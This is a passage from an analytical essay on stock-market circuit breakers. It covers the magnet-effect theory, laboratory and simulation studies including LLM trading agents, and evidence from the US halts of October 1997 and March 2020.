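The theory of the magnet effect predicts that a market down 6.5% will be more volatile, and more likely to fall further, than the same market would be if no halt lay at 7%. Faster trading near the threshold isn't enough to show this, because falling markets usually become more volatile with or without a halt ahead. Researchers can rarely observe the same market without the halt, and Sifat and Mohamad name the missing comparison as a weakness of most studies.

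The American rule allows a partial test of the magnet effect. A 7% fall triggers a Level 1 halt only before 3:25 p.m., and only once a day. If the effect is real, the pull of the 7% line should largely disappear after 3:25, and it should be absent when prices approach the line again after a halt that day. Equally heavy selling in those conditions would count against the theory. Days with such large falls are rare, though, and the comparison has to be close in time because Chen's model predicts that the effect fades through the afternoon anyway.

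Orders may be more informative than prices. Sifat and Mohamad list the signs to look for as a threshold nears: sell orders arrive faster, sellers replace limit orders with market orders to make sure they sell, and buyers cancel their bids. Arak and Cook, however, found in 1997 that US Treasury bond futures were slightly more likely to turn back from a price limit than to reach it, which they called a repellent effect. A threshold supports the price if traders expect others to buy near it, or if they hold back their own selling to avoid triggering a halt.

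Of the 33 empirical studies in the survey's table, 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. This is weaker support than it appears, because most of the studies examined daily price limits on single stocks or futures, where trading can often continue at the limit, and because researchers studying the same country reached opposite conclusions. Studies of stocks found the effect more often than studies of futures, perhaps because someone shut out of one futures contract can usually trade something similar.

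The length of the halt offers another test. Both the break-even example and Chen's model imply that, at the same distance from the trigger, a closure for the day should speed the fall more than a 15-minute pause. If markets with short halts showed the stronger rush to sell, fear of being locked in would be a poor explanation for it.

Trading after a halt can test Greenwald and Stein's argument that the pause brings buyers back. If buyers were holding back because they could not tell what price they would get, the reopening auction should attract more bids than there were just before the halt, and the gap between buying and selling prices should be narrower afterwards. The improvement should be larger when the fall came from a flood of orders than when it came from news.

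A price rebound after a halt does little to show which theory is right. Greenwald and Stein would expect one because buyers have returned, and Chen's model also implies one because the approaching halt had pushed the price too low.

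## Laboratory experiments and computer simulations

In a real crash, nobody knows what the shares are worth or how the day would have gone without a halt. A laboratory market avoids both problems. Participants trade an invented asset for real money, and the researcher knows its true value because the researcher sets what it pays. One group can trade under a halt rule while another trades the same asset without one. However, these experiments involve only a handful of traders, usually students, and small sums of money.

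### Student markets with and without halts

Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, ran nine experimental markets with eight traders each, nearly all master's students at Georgia Tech with some training in finance. The traders called out bids and offers for certificates that paid an uncertain dividend, and earned about $30 on average for two hours. Trading never stopped in three of the markets. In three others, a large price move could halt trading for 30 seconds, and in the remaining three, a large move could close the market for the rest of a three-minute period.

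A real circuit breaker responds to an index, so someone who trades a single stock can't tell from its price exactly when a halt will come. The researchers used cards to imitate this uncertainty. When a trade moved the price to between 5% and 10% above or below a reference value, an experimenter drew from a deck in which half the cards read "stop". Beyond 10%, nine in ten cards read "stop". Halts were common, and the markets that could close were open for an average of only 88 seconds of each 180.

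The halt rules made no clear difference to how far prices strayed from the certificates' expected value. Private information mattered much more. The average error was 21% in periods when two of the eight traders knew more than the rest about the dividend, against 6% and 11% in the other periods. The threat of closure increased trading per second of open market by more than a third, mainly in the periods with private information. One student facing closure "tried to get that first trade in ASAP", but nobody facing the 30-second halt reported trading sooner because of it.

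The break-even calculation predicts this difference. The short halt caused no rush, even though its thirty seconds were a sixth of the trading period, equivalent to 65 minutes of the American trading day. Subrahmanyam's theory also predicts that early trading will push prices around, but here it didn't make prices less accurate. One possible reason is that students hurried to buy as well as to sell, so much of the extra trading cancelled out. In a crash, most traders who hurry are selling.

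The trading rate in this experiment is an average over all the time a market was open, so it cannot show whether trading sped up as a threshold neared. If students trade fastest at the start of each period, the average would also make trading look faster in markets that closed early, because it would leave out their slow final minutes. Ackert and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they counted only trades before the first halt. That makes the comparison between closure and short halts fairly reliable, but it gives less support to the comparison with markets that never stopped.

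Many of these halts interrupted a price that was moving towards the certificate's true value as the informed traders' knowledge spread. In a second experiment, *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002) tested halts in a setting where they were more likely to help. In each period there was a 50% chance that two of the eight student traders knew the dividend. Otherwise nobody did, the certificate was worth $5 on average, and any large move away from $5 was a mistake. Such a mistake could spread if traders saw others buying and wrongly concluded that those buyers knew the dividend. A halt at that moment should have given everyone time to reconsider.

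| Result | No halt | 30-second halt | Closure for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: trades per 100 seconds of open market | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| First experiment: periods in which the last price fitted the private information | 17 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Second experiment, nobody informed: later trades at least 10% away from $5 | 4.9% | 52.3% | 10.7% |
| Second experiment, nobody informed: periods with a sustained overreaction | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

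The short halts seem to have made matters worse. Nine occurred in periods when nobody was informed, and after seven of those the price moved further from $5 or stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that the pause gave students time to dwell on irrelevant clues, while the threat of closure kept them focused on what mattered. *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles* (Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra, 2024) offers some indirect support for this. In its forecasting experiment, high time pressure kept prices steadier and closer to true value because participants used simpler forecasting methods.

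Ackert and colleagues conclude that their results show "unequivocally" that circuit breakers fail to temper such mistakes. Three markets per condition are too few to support so strong a claim. The 52.3% counts every trade separately, although a single mistaken belief can produce a dozen bad trades in a row. When they averaged the errors within each market and compared the three conditions, a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The markets without halts also had no sustained overreactions for a halt to correct. In an earlier experiment, Camerer and Weigelt saw traders imagine private information in 13 of 47 periods, close to the rate in the markets with short halts, so the three markets without halts may have been unusually calm.

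### A market with a reason to run

Participants in these experiments had little reason to flee the market, but Magnani and Munro gave theirs one. They put 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, into groups of four for 55 short rounds. Each student started a round with one unit of an asset and decided only when, if ever, to sell it. The first to sell got 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2. The round ended at a random moment, after 32 seconds on average. Half the time, everyone still holding the asset then received 20 points, and otherwise the computer forced them to sell at the remaining prices.

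At the outset, each of the four students can expect 12.5 points if they all hold to the end, so holding is best for the group. But bad news makes it tempting to sell before the others do. A student who trusts the others to hold gains by selling once the chance of a forced sale passes 80%, while one who expects to be left with the last 2 points gains by selling once it reaches 67%. In markets without halts, the first sale came when the chance was well below both thresholds, at 58% on average when the news was good quality and 52% when it was poor.

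Everyone saw a good or bad news signal every four seconds. The signal was right 67.5% of the time in some sessions and 53% in others, barely better than a coin toss. Half of the treatments added a halt, which froze the market for ten seconds if a second student tried to sell within three seconds of the first. Signals kept arriving during the freeze. Suppose students put the chance of a forced sale at 58% when the freeze began. Two good signals would lower their estimate to 24% in the sessions with more reliable news, but only to 52% in the others.

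When news was reliable, the halt raised groups' earnings by 6.7 percentage points of the maximum in rounds where the asset paid out, or roughly one fewer mistaken sale in every two or three such rounds. When news was unreliable, the halt lowered earnings by 5.6 points, and the first sale came about three seconds sooner than without a halt rule. In the second half of the rounds, the benefit was still 6.9 points, but the loss had shrunk to about 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The early selling also faded. Perhaps students needed practice before they stopped fearing the halt.

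There are reasons to discount both numbers. The statistical tests treat each round as a separate observation, though the same students played round after round. The students also had little money at stake, since the difference between receiving 20 points and 8 was worth 22 cents. Finally, a halt could delay sales as well as prevent them. In one round, bad signals during the freeze raised the chance of a forced sale above 95%, and two students sold as soon as the market reopened.

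Still, Magnani and Munro's experiment, in which participants received news during the halts, offers a plausible explanation for why the 30-second halts did so badly at Georgia Tech. Students there had extra time but no news. Theory and experiment agree fairly well that a halt helps when people learn something reliable during it.

These experiments don't test Greenwald and Stein's full argument. In Magnani and Munro's experiment, the only buyer was a computer with a fixed list of prices, so a halt could not bring buyers back. The Georgia Tech markets had human buyers, but trading resumed after a halt without the published imbalance and single-price auction that should provide most of the benefit. The experiments also left out the debts that drive the fall in Chen's model. Students who can lose only a few dollars and have no loans to repay are a poor guide to how a fund would trade when it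 must repay a lender that day.

### Simulated traders

An agent-based model is a computer program in which many simulated traders follow rules the researcher has written, and their combined orders set the price. The researcher can simulate the same crash thousands of times under different halt rules.

*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with data on nine halts in six countries in March 2020. To measure a magnet effect, the paper fits a quadratic curve to trading in the time before each halt. The curve includes the square of the time remaining, so it can bend. In an invented example, a market is down 5% twenty minutes before a halt, 5.5% ten minutes before, and 7% at the halt. It loses 0.5 percentage points in the first ten minutes and 1.5 in the next ten. The squared term captures this acceleration, which a straight line would miss.

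They found that prices did accelerate substantially before the halts and that traders' behaviour converged. But in most of the nine cases, trading volume fell during this phase and the market became more stable by their measures. This does not fit well with the usual account of the magnet effect, which predicts a surge in trading. Prices that fall faster on fewer trades look more like a sign that buyers have left the market, which was Greenwald and Stein's worry.

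The acceleration is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample includes only falls that reached the threshold and omits those that slowed and reversed. Choosing cases this way favours acceleration even if no trader was thinking about the halt.

The simulated market reproduces both the halts and the acceleration, and Dong and colleagues emphasise the role of changes in market conditions and in traders' behaviour. *Market Behaviors under the Stock Index Circuit Breaker using an Agent-based Approach* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related model of one such behaviour, in which traders in several stocks partly follow the index. The more strongly they follow it, the more often the market hits its circuit breaker. Following the index can make a fall self-reinforcing even if no trader fears a halt. A simulation that matches the data therefore shows that its rules are sufficient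 to produce the pattern, but other rules might produce it too. The model also produces more halts when the threshold is tighter, which would be true of almost any market because small falls are more common than large ones.

The rules given to simulated traders can determine a simulation's result. According to *Do Price Limits Hurt the Market?*, price limits reduced volatility in Westerhoff's models of 2003 and later, and they helped more when more traders followed trends. This is expected, because a limit that cuts a price move short also cuts short the trend these traders would have followed. The paper objects that fixing traders' rules in advance restricts how they can process information and what can emerge from the simulation.

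In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) simulated a price limit and a circuit breaker with equal settings and found that they had basically the same effect. This may be because the simulated traders did not look ahead. Human traders might respond to the two differently, because they can often keep trading at a price limit but not during a halt. However, only a trader who looks ahead and fears being locked in would act on that difference before the threshold is reached. Ackert and colleagues report that Coursey and Dyl (1990) found in a laboratory experiment that suspending trading reduced efficiency more than limiting prices did.

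More realistic simulators only partly solve this. In *EvoMarket*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that handles thousands of stocks, opening auctions and price limits. It adds corrective orders as it runs until its order book matches Chinese market records. The researchers point out that such records show only what happened under the rule in force at the time. A simulator that fits them closely reproduces how people traded under that rule, and they may well trade differently under a new one.

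### Markets of AI traders

Some researchers now let large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, decide what to buy and sell in simulated markets, instead of writing the traders' rules themselves. The evidence is mixed on how closely these traders resemble people. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that AI agents in a simulated auction showed classic patterns from behavioural finance. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models through an established laboratory market, with 30 trading periods and an asset of constant true value, and found that they did not trade as people do. So if a halt calms a market of language models, we can infer little about how it would affect students, let alone fund managers.

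The resemblance matters less if the traders being halted are AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models. None could halt trading without first calling the model, and no released code enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. For agents like these, a halt by the exchange may be the only stop that doesn't depend on the model.

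The same study measured how three language models traded after a fake headline and four real hoaxes, then put populations of agents that decide in the same way into a simulated market. It can compare flash crashes with and without the missing controls and the trading pause that US exchanges use. The agents deliberately include only the model's role in each decision and the time it takes to reason, so they represent what the published designs have in common rather than any particular one. A pause gives such an agent time for another round of reasoning. If the false headline is still its only news, Magnani and Munro's results suggest that the extra time won't help much.

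## The US market-wide halts of October 1997 and March 2020

Apart from laboratory experiments, the US evidence on market-wide halts comes from five days of trading. Researchers can't observe those same days without the halts, so they have compared the minutes before a halt with the minutes after it, or halt days with other bad days. A falling market changes for many reasons within half an hour, and researchers disagree mostly about which changes the halts caused.

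### Two halts on 27 October 1997

On Monday 27 October 1997, investors in New York worried about how falling share prices in Asia would affect American companies' profits. The Dow had closed on Friday at 7,715.41. At 2:36 p.m. on Monday it was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and the circuit breaker stopped trading for the first time since the exchanges had adopted it. CNNfn's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997) put the index at 7,361.04 at that moment.

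Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points and reached the second threshold. The second halt lasted an hour and the market normally closed at 4:00, so trading was over for the day, with the Dow down 7.18%. On Tuesday it fell a further 2.62% by 10:06 a.m., then rose sharply and closed up 4.71%.

SEC staff reconstructed both days from trading records and interviewed the twelve most active brokerage firms and the three most active mutual fund groups. Their report, *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), mainly criticizes the thresholds. Every firm said the first halt had come too soon. The Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. No firm had seen panic selling by its customers, and the staff found little sign of the vanishing liquidity that had been a concern in the Brady Report.

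The first halt seems to have done little good or harm. A few firms used the half hour to check whether their orders had gone through, but most waited. The New York Stock Exchange published expected reopening prices for only a few stocks, because most had no large imbalance of orders. By 3:10, four minutes after the halt ended, more than 82% of the S&P 500 stocks on that exchange were trading again. Traders at one firm thought this was almost too fast. They would have liked the exchange to publish expected prices for longer, so that investors could see which stocks had become cheap.

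The second halt, which closed the market half an hour early, was harder to defend, and none of the traders thought it had served much purpose. One firm lost an estimated $1 million or more because it could not close out an options position. Traders warned that many firms could have suffered severe losses of this kind if large numbers of options had been expiring that day. Brokers were also unsure how to handle orders still waiting when the market shut. Some traders blamed the early close for the next day's falls abroad, which reached 14% in Hong Kong. The staff thought it might have contributed, but noted that foreign markets had often dropped after American declines in which no circuit breaker operated.

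### The approach to each threshold

The 1997 rule provided a rough test of the break-even calculation. Holders faced a 30-minute halt at the first threshold and, because of the time of day, being locked in overnight at the second. If fear of being locked in speeds up selling, the market should have fallen faster toward the second threshold than toward the first, and the SEC's figures show that it did.

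| Period on 27 October 1997 | Average fall per minute, S&P 500 stocks | Effective spread, S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE | Effective spread, Dow stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% | 10.6 cents | 10.4 cents |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% | 12.9 cents | 14.0 cents |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10% | 18.1 cents | 23.4 cents |

The effective spread is twice the distance between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. It measures what traders paid to trade immediately, and it rose most after the first halt.

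Nearly all the firms told the SEC staff that the second threshold had a strong magnet effect. The staff also found a plausible explanation for it. Futures orders went through faster than stock orders, so traders who had only minutes left to hedge probably moved some of their selling into futures. Futures prices dropped sharply after 3:06, and stock traders took this as a sign that the market was about to close.

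Sell orders that piled up during the halt could also explain the fall, but the imbalances were small when trading reopened at 3:06. However, a market that has just lost 4.5% is likely to be volatile whether or not another threshold is near, and the fall did not speed up steadily as the second threshold approached. The worst minutes came at about 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25, and the decline eased just before 3:30. The staff concluded that the second threshold may have had some magnet effect, but that one event could not prove it.

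The evidence is weaker for the first threshold. The Dow came within seven points of it at 1:59 p.m., then recovered about 70 points by 2:10. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange did not rise appreciably just before the halt at 2:36, although it should have if holders were rushing to sell. Several firms that traded on quantitative models said they had not built the chance of a halt into those models and could not add it in an afternoon. Only a few firms reported institutions selling faster to beat the halt. Several others said customers who had been buying earlier in the day had held back because they were unsure what would happen in a halt, which nobody had experienced.

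Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, looked at this more closely. They rebuilt the list of waiting limit orders for 100 New York Stock Exchange stocks from order records, mostly at half-hour intervals. For comparison, they used the same days of the week in July and September 1997.

They compared three half-hours: one well away from the threshold (12:59 to 1:29), one that ended in the near miss (1:29 to 1:59), and one that ended in the halt (2:06 to 2:36). If falling prices alone explained traders' behaviour, all three should look similar, but if the threshold mattered, the closing minutes of the second and third should differ from those of the first.

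The evidence from sell orders is unclear. Traders sent many market orders to sell in the last nine minutes of both approaches to a halt, but they sent a similar number in one three-minute stretch of the first half-hour, and rather few between 2:18 and 2:30. Buy orders are clearer evidence, because traders cancelled unusually large ones in the last nine minutes of both approaches and did nothing similar in the first half-hour. Some of these traders were probably lowering their bids rather than leaving the market, but either way the next seller found fewer bids near the current price.

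### Few new orders during the halt

Greenwald and Stein's argument requires buyers to return to the market during a halt, but in 1997 they did not. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that during the halt, from 2:36 to 3:06, traders placed unusually few buy orders and cancelled about as many as normal, so waiting buy orders fell slightly, from 109,138 shares to 107,163. Among the 100 stocks, the number with no waiting buy orders rose from four to 15.

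The new bids were closer to the current price than the cancelled ones. They may have given prices some support at the reopening, but there were fewer bids below them if prices kept falling.

This result is fair evidence against the claim that any pause brings buyers back, but the halt was a poor test of the theory. Prices had fallen less than 5% and the market was still working, so few buyers had left and a halt could bring few back. The exchange had little information about order imbalances to publish. Traders also may not have known that they could send orders during a halt, and Goldstein and Kavajecz could not rule this out from the records.

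They were surprised to find that liquidity was much worse on Tuesday than on Monday. Until the first halt, the waiting orders looked much as they did in the comparison weeks. Many of them expired at the end of the day, and traders did not replace them on Tuesday morning. The average gap between the best waiting buy order and the best waiting sell order grew from $0.75 on Monday to $2.90 on Tuesday. The prices quoted on the exchange stayed only about 25 cents apart, because its specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading in each stock, and perhaps its floor brokers offered prices inside that gap. Traders may have held back because of the crash itself or because they feared another halt, and we can't tell which from a single crash that included a halt.

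Traders in Nasdaq stocks had better information that morning because they could trade before the 9:30 opening through Instinet, a private electronic system. All the Nasdaq traders whom SEC staff interviewed said its prices helped them greatly in setting their first quotes. This fits the laboratory finding that a halt helps most when people learn something during it.

### Four halts in March 2020

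The next market-wide halt came more than 22 years later, under the 2012 rule. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day. As the coronavirus spread, falls in the index triggered four Level 1 halts between 9 and 18 March, and the MWCB Working Group recorded their times to the second.

| Date | Index reached 7% down | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
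|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The first three falls started overnight. Before 9 March, Brent crude had dropped by as much as 30% after Saudi Arabia announced that it would pump more oil. Before 12 March, health authorities had declared a pandemic. The evening before the 16 March fall, the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to nearly zero. On 18 March the index rose at first, then began to slide at about 10:45 a.m. and reached the threshold a little over two hours later.

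When trading stopped on 16 March 2020, the vast majority of S&P 500 stocks had not yet held their opening auctions. The index could still register a 7% fall within a second, probably because its supplier used prices from all exchanges instead of only the listing exchange. The supplier had made that change after a disorderly morning in August 2015.

A halt this early in the day mostly delays the opening. Investors had already had all night to think about the news, so 15 more minutes could add little. The halt did give them a second auction, with published imbalances, when the market had barely started to trade. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen asked whether it was necessary to pause the market so often "when it was going through a major fundamental shock".

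An earlier task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms, which had started meeting before the pandemic, considered starting the circuit breaker at 9:45, setting a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes, or treating the futures price as a warning and halting stocks only at 13%. After 9 March, several members doubted that halts so early in the day made sense, but they changed their minds as more halts followed and firms got used to them. The task force decided that investors needed protection in the first minutes of trading, which are often the most volatile, and that next time bad news might arrive at 9:29, just before the market opens.

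### What the exchanges measured

The Working Group concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". It based this on comparing the four halt days with January 2020 and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May, a period that was turbulent throughout.

The group mainly measured how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were larger on the halt days than in either comparison period, and they shrank quickly after the reopening auctions. The group concluded that volatility had settled near January levels, but its detailed findings show that only exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, came back close to those levels. Other stocks settled at about the level of the turbulent period.

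So the halts did not leave the market in lasting disorder, but it is much less certain that they calmed it. Three of the four came in the first six minutes of trading, and volatility normally falls after the opening with or without a halt. In the body of its report, the group wrote only that the drop "may be an indication" that the halts had helped.

The group's second measure was the size of the auctions. Reopening auctions were smaller than ordinary opening auctions, as one would expect when many stocks had already opened a few minutes earlier. Each stock's opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as a normal opening auction in January, which the group took as evidence that the halts had not made liquidity disappear. But the comparison with January is weak, because investors were trading far more by March. On the halt days, they traded roughly five to nine times as many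 shares of the largest S&P 500 fund before the opening as they had in January. An auction of ordinary size may have been small for the number of people who wanted to trade.

The reopening auctions also depended more on a few firms. In almost every category of stock, the five firms most active in January's auctions accounted for a larger share of the reopenings than of the openings. The group saw this as a sign of how much reopening relies on the largest participants. That reliance is reassuring as long as those firms can be counted on to take part, but it would become a weakness if they ever failed to.

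Reopening went well, with every S&P 500 stock trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Stocks resumed trading fastest on 18 March, when all of them had been trading before the halt, prices had fallen gradually, and firms had already been through three halts in little more than a week. Firms had at first found the differences between the exchanges' procedures confusing, for instance over which orders they could send or cancel during a halt. Traders may have had the same trouble in 1997.

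One of those differences allows a comparison of two ways to restart trading. NYSE Arca and Cboe set a price range for each reopening auction and extended the auction if orders would have matched outside it, which gave more people time to respond. Nasdaq did not set a range. Across the four days, exchange-traded products that reopened with a price range were less likely to need a single-stock pause in the next 30 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the products listed on each exchange also differ in other ways, but Nasdaq has since adopted the same method as NYSE Arca and Cboe.

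The group's phrase "without causing harm" has a narrow basis. The group looked at whether stocks reopened, at what size and how smoothly. It did not examine who had been unable to sell, or whether anybody later had to sell at a worse price to meet a lender's demand. Markets also did not all stop on time. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after trading should have stopped. CME halted its futures by hand about a minute late and cancelled no trades. A firm that had bought options in that minute and hedged them with futures could therefore have lost the options and kept the hedge.

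The group's advisers came from Citadel Securities, Jane Street, BlackRock, Hudson River Trading, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. They included no academics or representatives of small investors. One member of the group had earlier served on the SEC advisory subcommittee that wanted the threshold raised to 10%, but now agreed that 7% could stay. That change of mind is some evidence for keeping 7%, even though the group was reviewing its own mechanism.

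### Futures that could fall no further

The clearest defect the halts exposed was in the futures market. Unlike a timed halt, a futures price limit sets a level beyond which the price cannot move, however long the pressure lasts, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. In March 2020 CME's overnight limit was 5%, and the E-mini contract fell to that limit on the nights before 9, 12 and 16 March.

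When a futures contract is stuck at 5% down, traders can infer that the market has fallen at least that far, but not how much further. Investors preparing for the 9:30 opening could not tell from futures whether stocks were about to open 6% down, with no halt, or 11% down, with a halt in the first second. The largest S&P 500 fund kept trading before the opening, and on 16 March its price ranged over almost 10%, compared with 0.66% on an average January morning. Investors could therefore still see prices, but from a market with less trading than index futures normally have.

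The Working Group reported that CME had widened the overnight limit to 7% on 12 October 2020, at the industry's request, to match the Level 1 threshold. CME also added a dynamic limit of 3.5% on overnight moves. The group considered matching the two markets by lowering the stock threshold to 5% instead, but rejected this because the 1997 halt had shown the problems with setting triggers too low.

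A 7% floor is an improvement, since traders who see futures reach it know that a Level 1 halt is likely at the opening. But futures still can't show how much further prices will fall. On 16 March they would have stuck at 7% down while investors tried to price a market that ended the day down 12%. The other change of October 2020, reopening futures five minutes before stocks, addresses this problem only during a daytime halt.

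In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver says the 2020 halts worked well but proposes replacing the overnight floor with the kind of halt used during the day, after which futures trading could resume at a lower price. It also proposes extending coordination between stocks and futures to the hours before the opening. The two markets' rules have differed before. When stock exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998, CME capped the daily fall in S&P 500 futures at 20%, so stocks could have kept falling after futures had stopped. The SEC approved the arrangement but urged CME to reconsider part of it.

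### Studies from outside the Working Group

In May 2022 the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, published a study of the four halts, *Circuit breakers and market quality*. According to its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, researchers took detailed trade and quote data for the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and for similar companies just outside it. They compared returns, volatility, spreads and the balance of buying and selling before and after each halt.

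According to *Circuit breakers and market quality*, returns on average became more stable after trading resumed, trading costs fell, selling pressure eased and prices carried more information. Stocks just inside and just outside the index behaved alike, which suggests that selling by index funds did not make the halts work differently. But that comparison cannot measure the effect of a halt, because trading in both groups stopped at the same moment. The main findings come from comparing trading before and after the halts, and they have the same problem with the opening minutes as the Working Group's findings.

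Firms that supply liquidity became more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock, which complicates the federation's conclusion that the halts were an effective safeguard. Market-wide halts may frighten these firms more, or such halts may happen on worse days.

A second study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences approach, which compares the change around an event with the change over the same interval in a comparison group that the event did not affect. For example, if volatility usually drops by a third between 9:35 and 9:50 but dropped by half on a halt day, only the difference counts as the halt's effect. This deals with the time-of-day problem if the comparison is good, but a good one is hard to find here. All American stocks stopped together, so the comparison has to come from other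 times or other markets, and no other days that spring were quite like those four.

The study found that volatility and quoted spreads rose immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, and purchases held up particularly well in the stocks that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market, although they worsened trading conditions at first.

The two studies appear to contradict each other on trading costs, possibly because they cover different periods. Costs could jump in the first minutes after a reopening and then fall below their level before the halt. In 1997, too, effective spreads were wider in the 24 minutes after the first halt than in the hour and a half before it. The extra buying of hard-hit stocks is the best evidence from any of the five days for Greenwald and Stein's argument that buyers will come back when they can see the price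 they will get, though wider spreads on reopening fit that argument less well.

Pauses in single stocks allow a better comparison, because some stocks keep trading while others stop. In *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, Moise (2023) used data from January to April 2020 to compare stocks that paused after hitting the edge of their price band with stocks that hit it and kept trading. Effective spreads were wider where a pause followed, but the stocks that paused may already have been in worse trouble. Moise also left out the market-wide halts, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

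### Did the 7% threshold pull the market down?

The Working Group denied that the 7% and 13% thresholds had a magnet effect. It argued that the index kept falling after all four halts, to between 8.01% and 12.18% below the previous close, and so reached levels unrelated to either threshold.

The magnet effect concerns the minutes before a halt, so this argument does not test it. After trading resumes, the price can fall further on bad news whether or not traders rushed to sell before the halt. The group's evidence only contradicts the idea that prices stay at the threshold, which supporters of the magnet effect do not claim.

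The three morning halts are of little use for properly testing whether traders rush to sell ahead of a halt. Trading lasted one second before the halt on 16 March and between four and six minutes on the other two mornings, while many stocks were still opening. Any rush to sell would have happened before 9:30, when futures were stuck at their floor and trading in the fund was far heavier than usual. Researchers who study only regular trading hours would miss it.

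The group also pointed to 11 March, when the index fell by as much as 6.07% and then rose again. Like the near miss at 1:59 p.m. in 1997, this shows that a market can come near the threshold without reaching it. No serious version of the theory rules that out. Chen's model predicts a higher chance of reaching the threshold, so a single near miss is little evidence against it.

Counting the days doesn't settle the question either. Between the introduction of limit up–limit down and the group's report, the S&P 500 fell 6% or more on five days and went on to fall 7% on four of them, which is about what chance would produce without any pull toward the threshold. If prices move at random with a daily volatility of 5%, a plausible figure for that fortnight, an index that is 6% down early in the session will reach 7% at some point that day about 84% of the time. With half the session left, the figure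 is still 78%.

The 13% threshold offers even less evidence. The group noted that on 16 March the index fell as much as 12.18% without triggering a Level 2 halt. But its own timeline shows the market recovering until the last 35 minutes, when it fell after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. Those minutes began at 3:25 p.m., after which a 13% fall no longer triggers a Level 2 halt. If the index reached its low then, as its close of about 12% down suggests, traders had no such halt to fear.

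Only the 18 March halt followed a long, visible approach in regular trading, and the evidence from that day leans against a magnet effect. The group described the fall as gradual, with no sudden break in prices. Between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m., the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January levels for most groups of securities, which would be unlikely if buyers were fleeing. But prices were already more volatile than usual in the last five minutes before the halt, and the measurement of shares on offer ended more than a minute before it. The SEC staff had published the speed of the 1997 fall at each stage, but the group did not do this for 18 March, so readers cannot check whether the fall sped up near the end.

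The World Federation of Exchanges reached the same conclusion as the Working Group but had better evidence, because its researchers examined trading before the halts. They found that traders held back from placing aggressive orders just before trading stopped, which is the opposite of panic. Dong and colleagues, who studied halts in six countries that month, also found that volume usually fell before a halt.

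Whether this rules out a magnet effect depends partly on how the effect is defined. The federation was looking for a rush to sell. Goldstein and Kavajecz also included the cancellation of bids, where they found their clearest evidence. Firms told the SEC staff in 1997 that some buyers had withdrawn as the market approached the first threshold. A price can fall faster because more people are selling or because fewer are buying, and the latter can happen without panic or a surge in volume. Subrahmanyam's later model predicts that informed traders will withdraw near a threshold.

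The American record gives little evidence that traders rush to trade before a 15-minute halt. Buyers may have held back to see what would happen, but the record doesn't show how much of that waiting would have occurred in any steep fall, even without a halt. The strongest signs of a rush come from the half hour before the 1997 market closed for the night, which is when the theory predicts one.

### The nearest approach since 2020

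No market-wide halt has occurred in the United States since 18 March 2020. The S&P 500 came closest on 4 April 2025, when it closed 5.97% down, about one percentage point short of a Level 1 halt.

Researchers could use that day to study the magnet effect. As in the near miss of 1997, the index approached the threshold without triggering a halt, and by then traders had four halts under the present rule to judge from. The exchanges' order records would show whether buyers cancelled bids faster as the index's fall neared 6% than as it neared 5%, and whether they did so less after the 3:25 cut-off. Either answer would be better evidence on the effect than anything the Working Group examined.

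## Pauses in single stocks: limit up–limit down

Market-wide halts have happened on only five days, so researchers have very little to compare. Pauses in single stocks are far more common. The United States had 1,278 of them on one morning in August 2015, while most of the market kept trading. With so many cases, researchers can compare different ways of restarting trading.

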